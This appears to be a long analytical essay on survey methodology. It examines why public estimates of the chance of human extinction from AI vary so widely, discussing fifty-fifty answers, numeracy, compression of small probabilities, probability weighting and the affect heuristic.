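In the invented survey, 20 people answered 50% in the blank box. Suppose only 4 would have done so on an explicit scale. One simple way to correct for this is to redistribute the 16 surplus answers in proportion to the other 80, so that each group grows by a fifth. That gives 36 people at 1%, 30 at 2%, 18 at 4% and 12 at 18%, with 4 left at 50%. The mean falls from 13.2% to about 5.8%, and the median stays at 2%.

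This result depends on the assumption that people who don't know would otherwise have answered like everyone else. They might instead have clicked anywhere on the scale. If the 16 surplus answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average would still be 50 and the mean would not change. A correction for extinction surveys would therefore need data on how people who say "fifty-fifty" answer when they see a scale, preferably from a question about extinction, because a pattern taken from health risks might not fit.

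### The polls of graduates and US adults

Answers of 50% could have raised the graduates' 2% median for extinction from AI by two percentage points at most, even if every one of them meant "I do not know". They probably don't explain much of the median's later fall to 1 in 30 million either. People who first wrote 50 may well have changed their answers after seeing a coin toss among the examples. But for the median to fall so far, many people who had already given low percentages probably had to give much lower numbers too.

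The 2023 poll of US adults is more exposed to this problem. Its respondents typed a number, as in the surveys that produced the blip, and the mean was 26%. In Gouret's examples from other surveys, between 21% and 32% of people answered 50. If the share here was in that range and all of those people meant "don't know", the mean of the remaining answers would be between about 15% and 20%. If the share was 21% and only 65% of those people meant "don't know", it would be about 22%. Such answers could therefore account for a good part of the one in four chance of extinction that Americans are said to see. But excluding them would bring the mean down to 4% only if nearly half of all respondents had answered 50 without meaning it.

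The effect on the poll's median is harder to judge. Under the more cautious assumptions, removing the 50s that mean "I do not know" would move the median to what had been the 43rd percentile of all answers, which is probably a modest change. Under the most extreme assumptions, with the highest share of 50s and all of them meaning "I do not know", it would move to the 34th percentile. The median would then match the graduates' 2% only if about a third of all US adults had answered 2% or less. That is possible, since zero and 1% were both common answers. But it depends on the most extreme assumptions, so fifty-fifty answers are better regarded as one contributor to the 15% median than as the explanation for it.

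Fifty-fifty answers explain even less of the 2026 panel's results, in which the public gave a much milder AI disaster a 35% chance, half the superforecasters' figure. Removing the 50s from the public's answers would lower the 35% or leave it unchanged, so it could not bring the public closer to the forecasters.

### A lecture audience at Harvard

In one recent survey on AI, the median answer was in the middle of the scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the talk that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him in a moderated conversation. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the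 same set of questions before and after the event.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that companies could develop it largely without interference. This outcome is broader than extinction, and the assumption may make it more likely. Participants chose among seven ranges. The median was in the middle range, 40–60%, before the event and in the next range up, 60–80%, afterwards. Kestin and Soares report the later median as 70%, the midpoint of its range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

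The ranges resemble the explicit scales that reduce fifty-fifty answers, but each also had a verbal label, and the middle one was labelled "roughly a coin flip". That label could have encouraged fifty-fifty answers, though one experiment gives some reason to think it did not. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, presented probabilities to 1,202 people in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers, with or without words, were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip than words alone. However, those participants were interpreting someone else's probabilities, while the Harvard audience was stating its own.

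The published totals limit how many people could have chosen the middle range. Before the event, 51 of the 89 people (57%) gave a probability of 40% or higher, and 38 gave a lower one. At least 7 people must have chosen the middle range for the median to fall there, and the mean of 50.5% rules out more than 34. Removing their answers would raise the median into the 60–80% range if there were about 7 of them, but lower it below 40% if there were about 34. So the "50%" from before the talk may describe an undecided audience, or one split between worried and unworried people with few in between.

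The figure from after the talk is more reliable. By then 58 of the 89 people were at 40% or above and 31 were below. The median had moved above the middle range, so at most 13 people can have been in that range. At least 45 had therefore chosen 60% or more, which is a majority even without any fifty-fifty answers.

Kestin and Soares also asked participants how confident they were in their probability, from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm, unchangeable view). Average confidence rose from 2.72 before the event to 3.02 after it, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People whose probability went up tended to become more confident, though the correlation was modest (0.29). Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% moved to a higher probability range, and average confidence rose by 0.80.

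This fits the idea that newcomers first picked 50% because they had no view, then moved away from it once they had one. But people who grew surer while going from 10% to 30%, or from 70% to 90%, would contribute to the same correlation. Showing that people who gave middle answers were less sure would require the average confidence within each range, and Kestin and Soares report confidence only for the whole group and by prior familiarity. If people at 40–60% were less confident than those on either side, that would support reading 50% as "I do not know". If confidence rose steadily from the lowest range to the highest, that would suggest that more alarmed people were simply more certain.

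A confidence rating may also be an imprecise way to tell whether "50%" means "I do not know", because unsure respondents can choose the middle of that scale too. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems will ever have experiences, the public's median confidence in its forecasts was 52% and AI researchers' was 51%, on a scale where 50% meant "somewhat confident". Individual ratings varied widely, so many people did use the rest of the scale. Still, the choice that Bruine de Bruin and Carman offered in 2012, between "a good estimate" and "don't know", has no middle option for undecided respondents.

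## Numeracy and rare events

People with low numeracy are more likely to answer 50% when they don't know, but trouble with numbers could distort extinction estimates in other ways. A respondent who thinks the chance is "one in a thousand" may write down a different probability. How often this happens depends on how well people handle fractions and percentages.

### The Lipkus and Berlin tests

*General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples* (Lipkus and colleagues, 2001) introduced the most widely used numeracy test. Lipkus and colleagues tried its 11 short questions on 463 Americans aged 40 and over, most of them well educated. Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues gave a translation to 300 adults who matched the Japanese population in age, gender and education (*Health numeracy in Japan*, 2012). The table shows how both groups did on six of the questions.

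| Question (shortened) | Answer | Correct, US | Correct, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk is biggest: 1%, 10% or 5%? | 10% | 84% | 97% |
| Which risk is biggest: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10? | 1 in 10 | 78% | 95% |
| A risk of 20 out of 100 is what percentage? | 20% | 70% | 93% |
| How many of 1,000 rolls of a die come up even? | 500 | 55% | 85% |
| With a .0005 chance of infection, how many of 10,000 people catch the virus? | 5 | 49% | 69% |
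| If 1 lottery ticket in 1,000 wins a car, what percentage of tickets win? | 0.1% | 21% | 73% |

The lottery question is the most relevant to extinction surveys, because it requires people to turn a small chance into a percentage. Nearly four in five of the Americans got it wrong.

The test is too easy to separate good students from very good ones. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues found in *Measuring Risk Literacy* (2012) that 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, averaged 9.7 out of 11, so they designed the harder Berlin Numeracy Test. In one of its four questions, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom is poisonous with a probability of 20%, and any other mushroom with a probability of 5%. Test-takers must work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. Out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous, so the answer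 is 50%.

The computer version chooses each question so that about half of the educated people who reach it will get it right. When 1,612 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, took the test, 49% scored in the lowest of its four bands. People who score higher tend to understand everyday risks better. On questions about topics such as cancer screening and weather forecasts, the lowest-scoring quarter of the Berlin sample answered 66% correctly, compared with 84% for the highest-scoring quarter.

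Neither test includes the very small probabilities that matter most here. The smallest probability in the Lipkus test is .0005, or 1 in 2,000, and the Berlin questions use only much larger ones. A perfect score on both therefore does not show that someone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million.

### Errors below one per cent

A respondent who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand should type 0.1 into a percentage box. Typing 1 overstates that chance by a factor of ten, while typing 0.001, which is one in a thousand written as a decimal, understates it by a factor of 100. Misplaced decimals can therefore push answers either way, unless the box accepts only whole numbers.

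A person who fails the lottery question may still understand small percentages. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, suggest that the difficulty may lie in moving the decimal point rather than in understanding the percentage. Patients can avoid that step when a leaflet gives them the percentage, but survey respondents have to produce it themselves. The poor scores are therefore a greater concern for surveys than for leaflets.

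The one-in-X format requires no decimals, but people can mistake a larger X for a larger risk. In the US sample, 22% failed to pick 1 in 10 as the biggest of three risks. Suppose a fifth of the tournament's graduates made this mistake and all wrote a very large X to express alarm. Removing their answers would shift the median X only to the 40th percentile of the original answers. The median would change greatly only if the answers between the 40th and 50th percentiles were far apart.

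Other people attend mainly to the top number of a ratio. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that people tend to see 10 in 200 as riskier than 1 in 20, though the two are equal. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 1 in 12 seems more probable than 3 in 36, so the top number cannot be all that matters. In the one-in-X format, the top number is always 1, so a person who pays little attention to X will read every answer in much the same way, as one unlucky case.

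Even someone who makes none of these mistakes may feel no difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. In a city of 10 million people, the first risk would kill about 1,000 and the second about one, but the ratios alone don't bring those numbers to mind. Trevena and colleagues recommend small denominators such as 100, which people understand and remember better than 10,000. Small denominators don't help with a chance of 1 in 10 million, because the expected number of cases among 100 people is practically zero. Karger suspects that many people cannot tell such probabilities apart, which is plausible, but the standard tests don't measure this ability.

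### Higher estimates or noisier ones

Low numeracy could make people's estimates higher, or it could make them noisier, with some far too high and others far too low. Noise can raise a group's mean estimate even when its typical member is not alarmed. Suppose everyone in a group thinks the chance of some disaster is 2%. If they all write 6%, the mean and the median are both 6%. If a third write 0.2%, a third 2% and a third 20%, the median is still 2% but the mean is 7.4%.

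Research on illness gives some support to both possibilities. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical decisions, less numerate participants rated the likelihood of breast cancer at 3.13 on average, compared with 2.18 among more numerate ones. The difference is fairly large, at about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their mean). But the less numerate group's answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.74 against 1.01, so a few very high ratings could have produced part of the difference.

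*Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* reports how 34 women in New York, many with low numeracy, estimated their own risk of breast cancer. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The average was 10.4% for the next five years and 13.1% for a lifetime, only about a quarter higher despite the much longer period. The standard deviation of the five-year estimates was 22.4 points, more than twice the mean, which suggests many low answers and a few extremely high ones. After the women used a computer program that explained the risks, the five-year average fell to 5.3% and the standard deviation to 12.1 points. The group was small, but the pattern resembles the 2023 poll on AI, where the most common answer was far below the mean.

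The evidence that numeracy affects the quality of judgements is stronger. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, showed 213 Swedish adults statements such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica". Participants judged each one true or false and gave their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Less numerate people were more overconfident, even after the analysis allowed for age, gender, reasoning ability and knowledge of geography. The effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of −0.21, where 0 would mean no relation). Because the scale began at 50%, the study cannot show how these people would use probabilities below 50%, where most extinction estimates lie.

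Okamoto and colleagues also found that wording influenced less numerate people more. They described the risk of an operation once as a survival rate and once as a death rate. Ratings from participants with lower numeracy scores differed by an average of 0.22 points between the two versions, while those with higher scores gave almost the same rating both times. Less numerate respondents could similarly change their extinction estimates more when the format changes.

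Only one of these studies tried to change people's numeracy. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021), 259 people practised estimating sums or differences over six sessions, while 62 others practised a memory task. Afterwards the arithmetic group scored slightly higher on a seven-question numeracy test (about 3.9 against 3.4). Everyone then estimated the chance of theft over one year and over five. Judgements were inconsistent if, for example, someone rated a theft more likely within one year than within five. By one scoring method, 33% of the arithmetic group's judgements were inconsistent, compared with 42% of the memory group's. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference was significant under a second method.

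The experiment suggests that better numeracy makes risk judgements less noisy, but more consistent estimates are not necessarily lower. For example, a person who gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2050 and a 30% chance by 2100 is consistent.

### Numeracy and AI estimates in the same people

No published survey appears to have measured both numeracy and estimates of extinction from AI in the same people, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it counts against poor numeracy as the main explanation for high estimates. Kestin and Soares compare their Harvard audience with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Most AI researchers can presumably turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage, so people can give high estimates without having poor numeracy. Lay respondents could still give similar estimates for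 a different reason, such as poor numeracy.

A direct study would be inexpensive. For samples of the general population, Cokely and colleagues suggest combining the Berlin test with three older, easier questions, and the combined test takes under four minutes. Researchers could then ask participants to estimate the chances of extinction from AI and of rare events with known frequencies, such as death by lightning, with some answering in percentages and others in one-in-X form.

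If low numeracy raises extinction estimates, less numerate participants' answers should have a higher median as well as more scatter. The difference should remain after excluding answers of 50% that mean "I do not know". Less numerate participants should also overestimate the risk of death by lightning more than others do. If the gap appeared only for AI, it would more likely reflect what people know or fear about AI. If decimals are the problem, the gap should be smaller when participants answer in a one-in-X format.

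Even together, these results would leave room for another explanation, because numeracy correlates with other abilities. In Winman and colleagues' sample, its correlation with a test of abstract reasoning was 0.46. Researchers could address this by showing a random half of participants a short conversion table, in which 1 in 1,000 equals 0.1% and 1 in a million equals 0.0001%. If the table lowered the estimates of less numerate people in particular, trouble with percentages would be a likely cause of their high estimates. The table would have to leave out real events such as lightning deaths, which could anchor people's estimates.

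### The graduates' numeracy

The graduates in the tournament's public survey should be better with numbers than the average adult. They could still make the errors described above, since the Americans who did badly on the lottery question were also well educated. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* reports that numeracy predicts good judgement even among highly educated people, partly because the more numerate deliberate longer and assess their own judgements more accurately.

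But the graduates' numeracy is unlikely to have changed much between the percentage survey and the one-in-X survey. Low numeracy might explain why the new format and examples changed their answers so much, but we can't infer from it which answer was closer to what they believed.

Numeracy is more likely to explain part of the gap between the graduates' 2% and the 15% among US adults, since less educated people score lower on numeracy tests. A first check would be to compare graduates with non-graduates within the US poll, because they all answered the same questionnaire in the same week.

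### Motivated numeracy

Being good with numbers might also help people defend what they already believe. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), in which Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of invented results about either a skin cream or gun control and asked what the results meant.

*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* describes a problem in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the data favour gun control. Anyone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime.

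In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, the most numerate participants did much better than others on the skin cream problem, but their answers on gun control were the most politically divided. The researchers concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, working through the figures when the obvious answer is unwelcome to their side.

Most attempts to repeat this result have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The count depends on how the finding is defined. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 people in Western Europe and reported reproducing the effect, but they did not find more polarisation among the highly numerate, and Stagnaro and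 colleagues list the study as a failure. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, with 1,114 participants, found no political bias in how Democrats and Republicans read data about the pandemic.

Two of the original researchers had argued that the failures might come from small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But higher numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. This is good evidence against the idea that numeracy makes political bias worse, but it also suggests that numeracy does little to remove it.

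Doing the arithmetic for people may help more. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar problem about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to calculate the answer reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their existing opinions partly because the calculation is hard. Extinction from AI has no past cases from which to calculate a percentage, so even a highly numerate respondent has to rely on opinion.

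## How small probabilities are pulled towards the middle

Respondents who have no trouble with percentages may still report a higher chance of extinction than they believe. Psychologists have long found that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, but this pattern has at least three possible causes, which are easy to confuse. Random mistakes can raise a group's average estimate of a small probability even if the typical member makes none. People may give numbers closer to the middle of the scale than their information suggests. They may also let a small probability influence their choices more than it should, even when they know its size.

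### Random error near zero

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% can give an answer that is at most 0.1 percentage points too low, because the scale stops at zero, but up to 99.9 points too high. Random errors therefore don't cancel out.

Suppose everyone in a survey believes the probability of extinction is 0.1%, but 5% of them answer carelessly and their answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The careless answers average 50%, so the mean of the whole survey is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%, which is 26 times what everyone believes. The median stays at about 0.1%.

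Moving the median would take many careless answers. About 51% of the answers would have to be random to lift it from 0.1% to the graduates' 2%, and about 59% to lift it to the 15% found among US adults. In the second case the mean would be about 29%, not far from the poll's actual 26%, so the median and mean alone don't rule this out. But about 29% of all respondents would then have answered above 50%, which someone with the raw data could check.

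Research on forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known also suggests that averages end up too close to the middle. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters, in which moving the group's combined probabilities towards 0 or 100% generally made them more accurate. The paper also summarises an analysis of the same data by Baron and colleagues, who found that medians needed less of this correction than means, and experts less than non-experts. They attributed the problem partly to errors near the ends of the scale, which fall mostly towards the middle, and partly to forecasters giving less extreme probabilities because they felt they were missing information.

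Random error can make the same people look both too cautious and too confident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this to explain why two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. For example, suppose a judge estimates the chances of 300 events, 100 each with a true chance of 10%, 50% and 90%. In each group, the judge assigns the right figure to 80 events and each of the two wrong figures to 10. For events with a true chance of 10%, the average judgement is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 90, or 22%, which looks too cautious. But 22% of the events the judge put at 10% will also happen, so the same judge looks too confident.

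Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explain overconfidence this way seem to use the word in a different sense from the psychologists who first studied it, but the arithmetic holds either way. Although neither calculation is possible for extinction, asking the same people the same question twice would at least show how much their answers vary by chance.

### Compression in log odds

Random error scatters answers around what people believe. Compression moves them all in a particular direction, so it can change the median as well. Psychologists often describe it with a formula that is linear in log odds:

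logit(reported) = g × logit(p) + (1 − g) × logit(p₀)

Here p is the probability that the person's information supports, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The answer moves towards p₀, a typical or expected probability, and the weight g determines how far. If g is 1, the person reports p unchanged, and if g is 0, the person reports p₀ whatever the information.

If someone believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 and p₀ is 35%, the log odds are −9.21 for the belief and −0.62 for p₀. With g = 0.5, the reported log odds are halfway between them, at about −4.91, or a probability of about 0.7%. The table applies the same g and p₀, chosen only for illustration, to other beliefs.

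| Belief | Reported probability | Reported ÷ belief |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53% | 0.76 |
| 35% | 35% | 1 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73% | 73 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.073% | 730 |
| 1 in 30 million | 0.013% | 4,000 |

As the belief gets smaller, the stated probability exaggerates it by a larger factor, although the difference in percentage points soon becomes negligible. If we run the formula backwards, the graduates' 2% for extinction from AI would correspond to a belief of about 0.08%, and the US adults' 15% to about 5.5%. Compression of this strength would put the graduates' belief below the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the US adults' belief would still be about 14 times that figure.

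### Estimates of population shares

The best evidence for compression in surveys comes from questions with known answers, such as what percentage of a country's people are immigrants. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) reanalysed two international surveys. One asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about several groups, and the other asked 38,339 people in 20 European countries what share of the population was born abroad. People overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones for 95 of 98 items in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second.

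Landy and colleagues then calculated what people would say if they knew every share exactly but compressed their answers according to the formula. People's actual answers typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points in the first survey and 9 in the second, but from the calculated answers by only 6 and 5. Some apparent prejudices changed direction after accounting for compression. In every country in the first survey, people overestimated the immigrant population, in some cases by a factor of eight, but in most countries their estimates were lower than the formula predicted for a group of that size.

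The fit is good for a formula with only two adjustable values, though the researchers chose those values to fit the same data. They also used national averages, which random error can push towards the middle without any compression. *The psychophysics of society* (Marghetis, Guay and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by analysing the individual answers of 400 Americans about 24 groups. The formula reduced the error by at least half. People who did worse on the Berlin numeracy questions or knew less about politics compressed their answers more, as expected if compression reflects uncertainty.

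How far people misjudge a share seems to depend more on its size than on what it is a share of. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors for ethnic minorities as for passport holders and owners of washing machines. Few people have strong feelings about washing machines, so a high estimate of a small quantity is not in itself a sign of fear.

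Some of the error may arise before people turn an impression into a number. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, point to experiments in which 45% of the faces shown were Black, but participants put the share above 50%. A pull towards an expected minority share below 50% cannot produce that result. Kardosh and Sklar argue that rare things attract attention and are easier to remember, so people's impression is already too high. They accept that compression also contributes.

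None of this research covers probabilities as small as those in extinction surveys. Marghetis and colleagues replaced answers of zero with 0.1% so that they could take logarithms, and the smallest groups they asked about were around that size. Applying their formula to a belief of one in a million means extrapolating to a probability about a thousand times smaller than the smallest in their data. Even within the range of the data, the strength of compression varies. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2022 what share of adults are transgender, the average answer was 21%, against a true figure of 0.6%. With g = 0.5 and p₀ = 35%, the formula gives only about 5%. To produce 21%, g would have to be about 0.16, or many wild guesses would have to be raising the average.

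### Compression as a sensible correction

Landy and colleagues consider compression a reasonable response to uncertainty. Someone who has hardly ever met a Cambodian American may just live where there are few of them. Most groups that people hear about are also larger, so it is sensible to estimate a somewhat higher share of the population than personal experience suggests. Adjusting estimates this way makes them too high for the smallest groups but reduces the person's errors overall.

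A similar argument applies to extinction. Suppose someone reasons that the chance of AI causing human extinction is one in a billion, but allows a 1% chance that this reasoning is flawed, and would put the risk at 10% if it were. Their overall probability should then be at least 0.1%, a million times the original figure. An analyst who adjusted that answer back to one in a billion would be removing the person's justified doubt about their own reasoning.

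How large this allowance should be depends on what counts as a typical probability, and people have better grounds for choosing a typical population share than a typical extinction probability. Every group has a complement (immigrants and non-immigrants, for example), so the average of all possible shares is exactly 50%. People also have some experience of how large groups tend to be. Nobody has comparable experience of known extinction probabilities, so a respondent may take p₀ from elections, weather forecasts or the middle of the answer scale. The pull towards p₀ would then have no good justification.

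People appear to compress probabilities as well as population shares, even with money at stake. In *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty*, Foster, Frijters and colleagues (2018) had people bet on a car in a computerised race. At three pit stops, participants estimated how many times out of 1,000 their car would win from that position, and the researchers found the true figure by simulation. Participants overestimated low chances and underestimated high ones, and they improved little over six races. Those who were less sure of their estimates were more pessimistic and responded less to real changes in their chances. Pessimism here meant giving a low probability of winning, so the result doesn't mean that unsure people would give a high probability of disaster.

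### How the pattern might arise

Theories of why people compress probabilities differ on what happens close to zero. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the brain registers a probability imprecisely and then makes its best guess from the noisy signal. That guess can be biased away from the ends of the scale, away from values that the brain registers most precisely, and towards values that the person expects to encounter.

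If the brain were equally precise everywhere, the first of these biases would be strongest at 0 and 100%. If instead it registers log odds, it is most precise near those ends and that bias disappears. The remaining bias is approximately 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) when the person has no expectation favouring any value, where σ measures the noise in log odds and is assumed to be small. For tiny p, this is close to 2σ² times p. With σ = 0.3, a chance of one in a thousand becomes 1.18 in a thousand, and one in a million becomes 1.18 in a million. The exaggeration stays at 18%, whereas in the table above it rises from 7-fold to 4,000-fold. The two accounts can produce similar curves over the range that experiments cover but differ enormously for extinction.

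Tong and colleagues compared several such models on data from lottery tasks and from 86 people who had estimated the percentage of black or white dots in a display. In their own model, the mind represents probabilities most precisely near 0% and 100%, and its expectations depend on the task. This model fitted the data better than fixed distortion functions, and better than an earlier model in which the mind represents log odds only within a limited window and treats everything beyond the edge as equally extreme.

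That earlier model may still help explain answers to surveys about extinction. In Medical Xpress (2020), the psychologist Maloney, who helped develop the model, compares the brain to a microscope with variable magnification, which can cover a wide range of probabilities roughly or a narrow range precisely. Maloney's example of a narrow range is causes of death, whose probabilities are all small. According to *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, the frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude, and adapting to one part of such a range changes how large a given frequency seems. A person adapted to the probabilities in election forecasts might then see no difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion.

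The ends of the range may also depend on how a task presents the range. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (Bedi, 2025) added a boundary at 50% to a lottery task. The usual distortion then appeared separately on each side of the new boundary, and the same people's valuations of lotteries shifted by about 15%.

### Probability weighting in choices

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, also includes a curve that raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Its outputs are decision weights, which describe how much influence a probability has on a choice. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, which *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* also uses, the weight is

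w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. Assuming they value every dollar equally, someone told they have a 1% chance of losing $100 might pay up to $4 for insurance. They still know that the chance is 1%, and would say so if asked.

Putting the superforecasters' 0.38% into this function gives a weight of about 2.1%, almost exactly the public's 2% for extinction from AI. But researchers infer decision weights from choices between options with stated odds, whereas the graduates were given neither options nor odds and were asked for a probability. The function does not describe how people report a probability, so the match doesn't show that the public agrees with the superforecasters about the danger and merely overweights it.

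The match also depends on which figures one compares. If the graduates had started from the AI experts' 3%, the function would give 8%. To give a weight of 15%, matching the US adults, the function would need a starting probability of about 8%, some 20 times the superforecasters' figure. One close match is not surprising when there are several groups and questions to choose from.

Compression and weighting can also happen in sequence. A person might compress a belief of 0.08% into a considered estimate of 2%, then act as if the chance were about 6% when choosing whether to pay for protection. A government that used the weighting function to recover people's beliefs from survey answers would be correcting for weighting that the respondents had not applied.

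### Odds learned from experience

People overweight rare events mainly when someone tells them the odds. When they learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly, they often choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. The same person can overweight small probabilities in gambles with stated odds and underweight them in a mathematically equivalent task where the outcome depends on their own movements.

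Luck in sampling explains part of the gap. If an option has a 1% chance of causing a loss on each try, about 82% of people who try it 20 times will never see a loss. They have no reason to fear one, while those who do see one may fear it too much.

Extinction doesn't fit neatly under either experience or description. Everyone has only ever seen humanity survive, which may help explain why some people give extinction from AI no chance at all. But this record is less reassuring than 20 safe tries of a gamble, because nobody could be alive to remember an extinction. It is also weak evidence about a new technology. Description is the closer comparison, since people learn about the danger from news, films and arguments, but most of these give no odds. A reader who accepts one of the researchers' estimates now in the news is much like someone told the odds of a gamble, and might then give the danger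 more weight than the estimate warrants when choosing what to support. Neither side of the gap gives a firm prediction for the surveys of 2022 and 2023, and both concern choices rather than stated probabilities.

### One belief and two formats

The fall in the graduates' median from 2% to 1 in 30 million is hard to explain with any of these accounts. A fixed transformation turns each belief into one reported number, so no single transformation can produce both medians if the graduates' beliefs stayed the same.

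Running the compression formula backwards to recover the graduates' opinion gives two opinions that are even further apart than their answers. With g = 0.5 and p₀ = 35%, an answer of 2% corresponds to a belief of about 1 in 1,300, and an answer of 1 in 30 million corresponds to a belief of about 1 in 500 trillion.

One way to save the formula is to let p₀ change with the question. Respondents might regard 35% as a typical value when they see a percentage box, and something far smaller after reading about lightning deaths. But if g stays at 0.5, the odds for the two values of p₀ have to differ by a factor of about 375 billion. Even a change from 35% to 1 in 10 million, the rarest of the examples, falls far short of that. The required difference shrinks only if g is smaller, and a g near zero would mean that the graduates were mostly anchoring on the value the questionnaire suggested, with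 hardly any contribution from their beliefs about AI.

An experiment by YouGov in 2025 also suggests that reference figures do more than undo compression. YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the sizes of five groups, after telling a random half how many people make up 3% and 20% of the adult population. Reducing compression would have lowered estimates of small groups and raised estimates of large ones, but estimates were generally lower among people given the figures. Their estimates were more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and their overall error was larger. Both reference figures were low, so respondents may have been drawn towards them. The graduates' examples, most of them much rarer, could have had a similar but larger effect.

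Random error does no better, since it can explain a change in a median only if about half the answers are close to meaningless.

### A likely event

Compression should lower estimates of likely events, so the 2026 panel can be used as a second test. The public gave a far milder AI disaster a 35% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 70%. In 2022, the public's estimate for extinction had been higher than the superforecasters'. One would expect both results if the two groups had the same information and the public compressed its answers more.

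The formula can reproduce both results exactly, with g = 0.51 and p₀ of about 10%, but two adjustable values can be made to fit any two such points. A third point, extinction from any cause, is somewhat encouraging, since the same values turn the superforecasters' 1% into about 3%, and the graduates said 5%. However, this rough comparison assumes that the public's information supports the superforecasters' probabilities. If the experts' figures are the starting point instead, there is no crossover, because the public was below the experts on both extinction from AI and the milder disaster.

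The size of the gap in 2026 is harder to explain than its direction. Purely random answers average 50%, so random error could not lower the mean of a group that believes 70% to 35%. Compression with the illustrative values used earlier would lower it to 53%, and prospect theory's weighting function, though not meant for this use, would lower it to 59%. Only a pull towards a much lower value would explain the whole gap. A simpler possibility is that many members of the public really think such a disaster is less likely than the superforecasters do, perhaps because they know less about how it could happen.

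## Dread, vivid scenarios and judged likelihood

Surveys about extinction from AI ask people to judge a frightening subject that few of them have studied, so respondents may well rely partly on their feelings instead of reasoning. Fear, or wording that brings a particular disaster to mind, could then raise their estimates.

### The affect heuristic

People tend to ban or give up activities that are both dangerous and useless, so most of the dangerous activities that remain have considerable benefits. Yet people usually rate the activities they consider riskier as less beneficial. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) attributed this to the affect heuristic, in which people base both ratings on an overall good or bad feeling about the activity. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will then call it dangerous and of little use without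 having weighed its risks or benefits.

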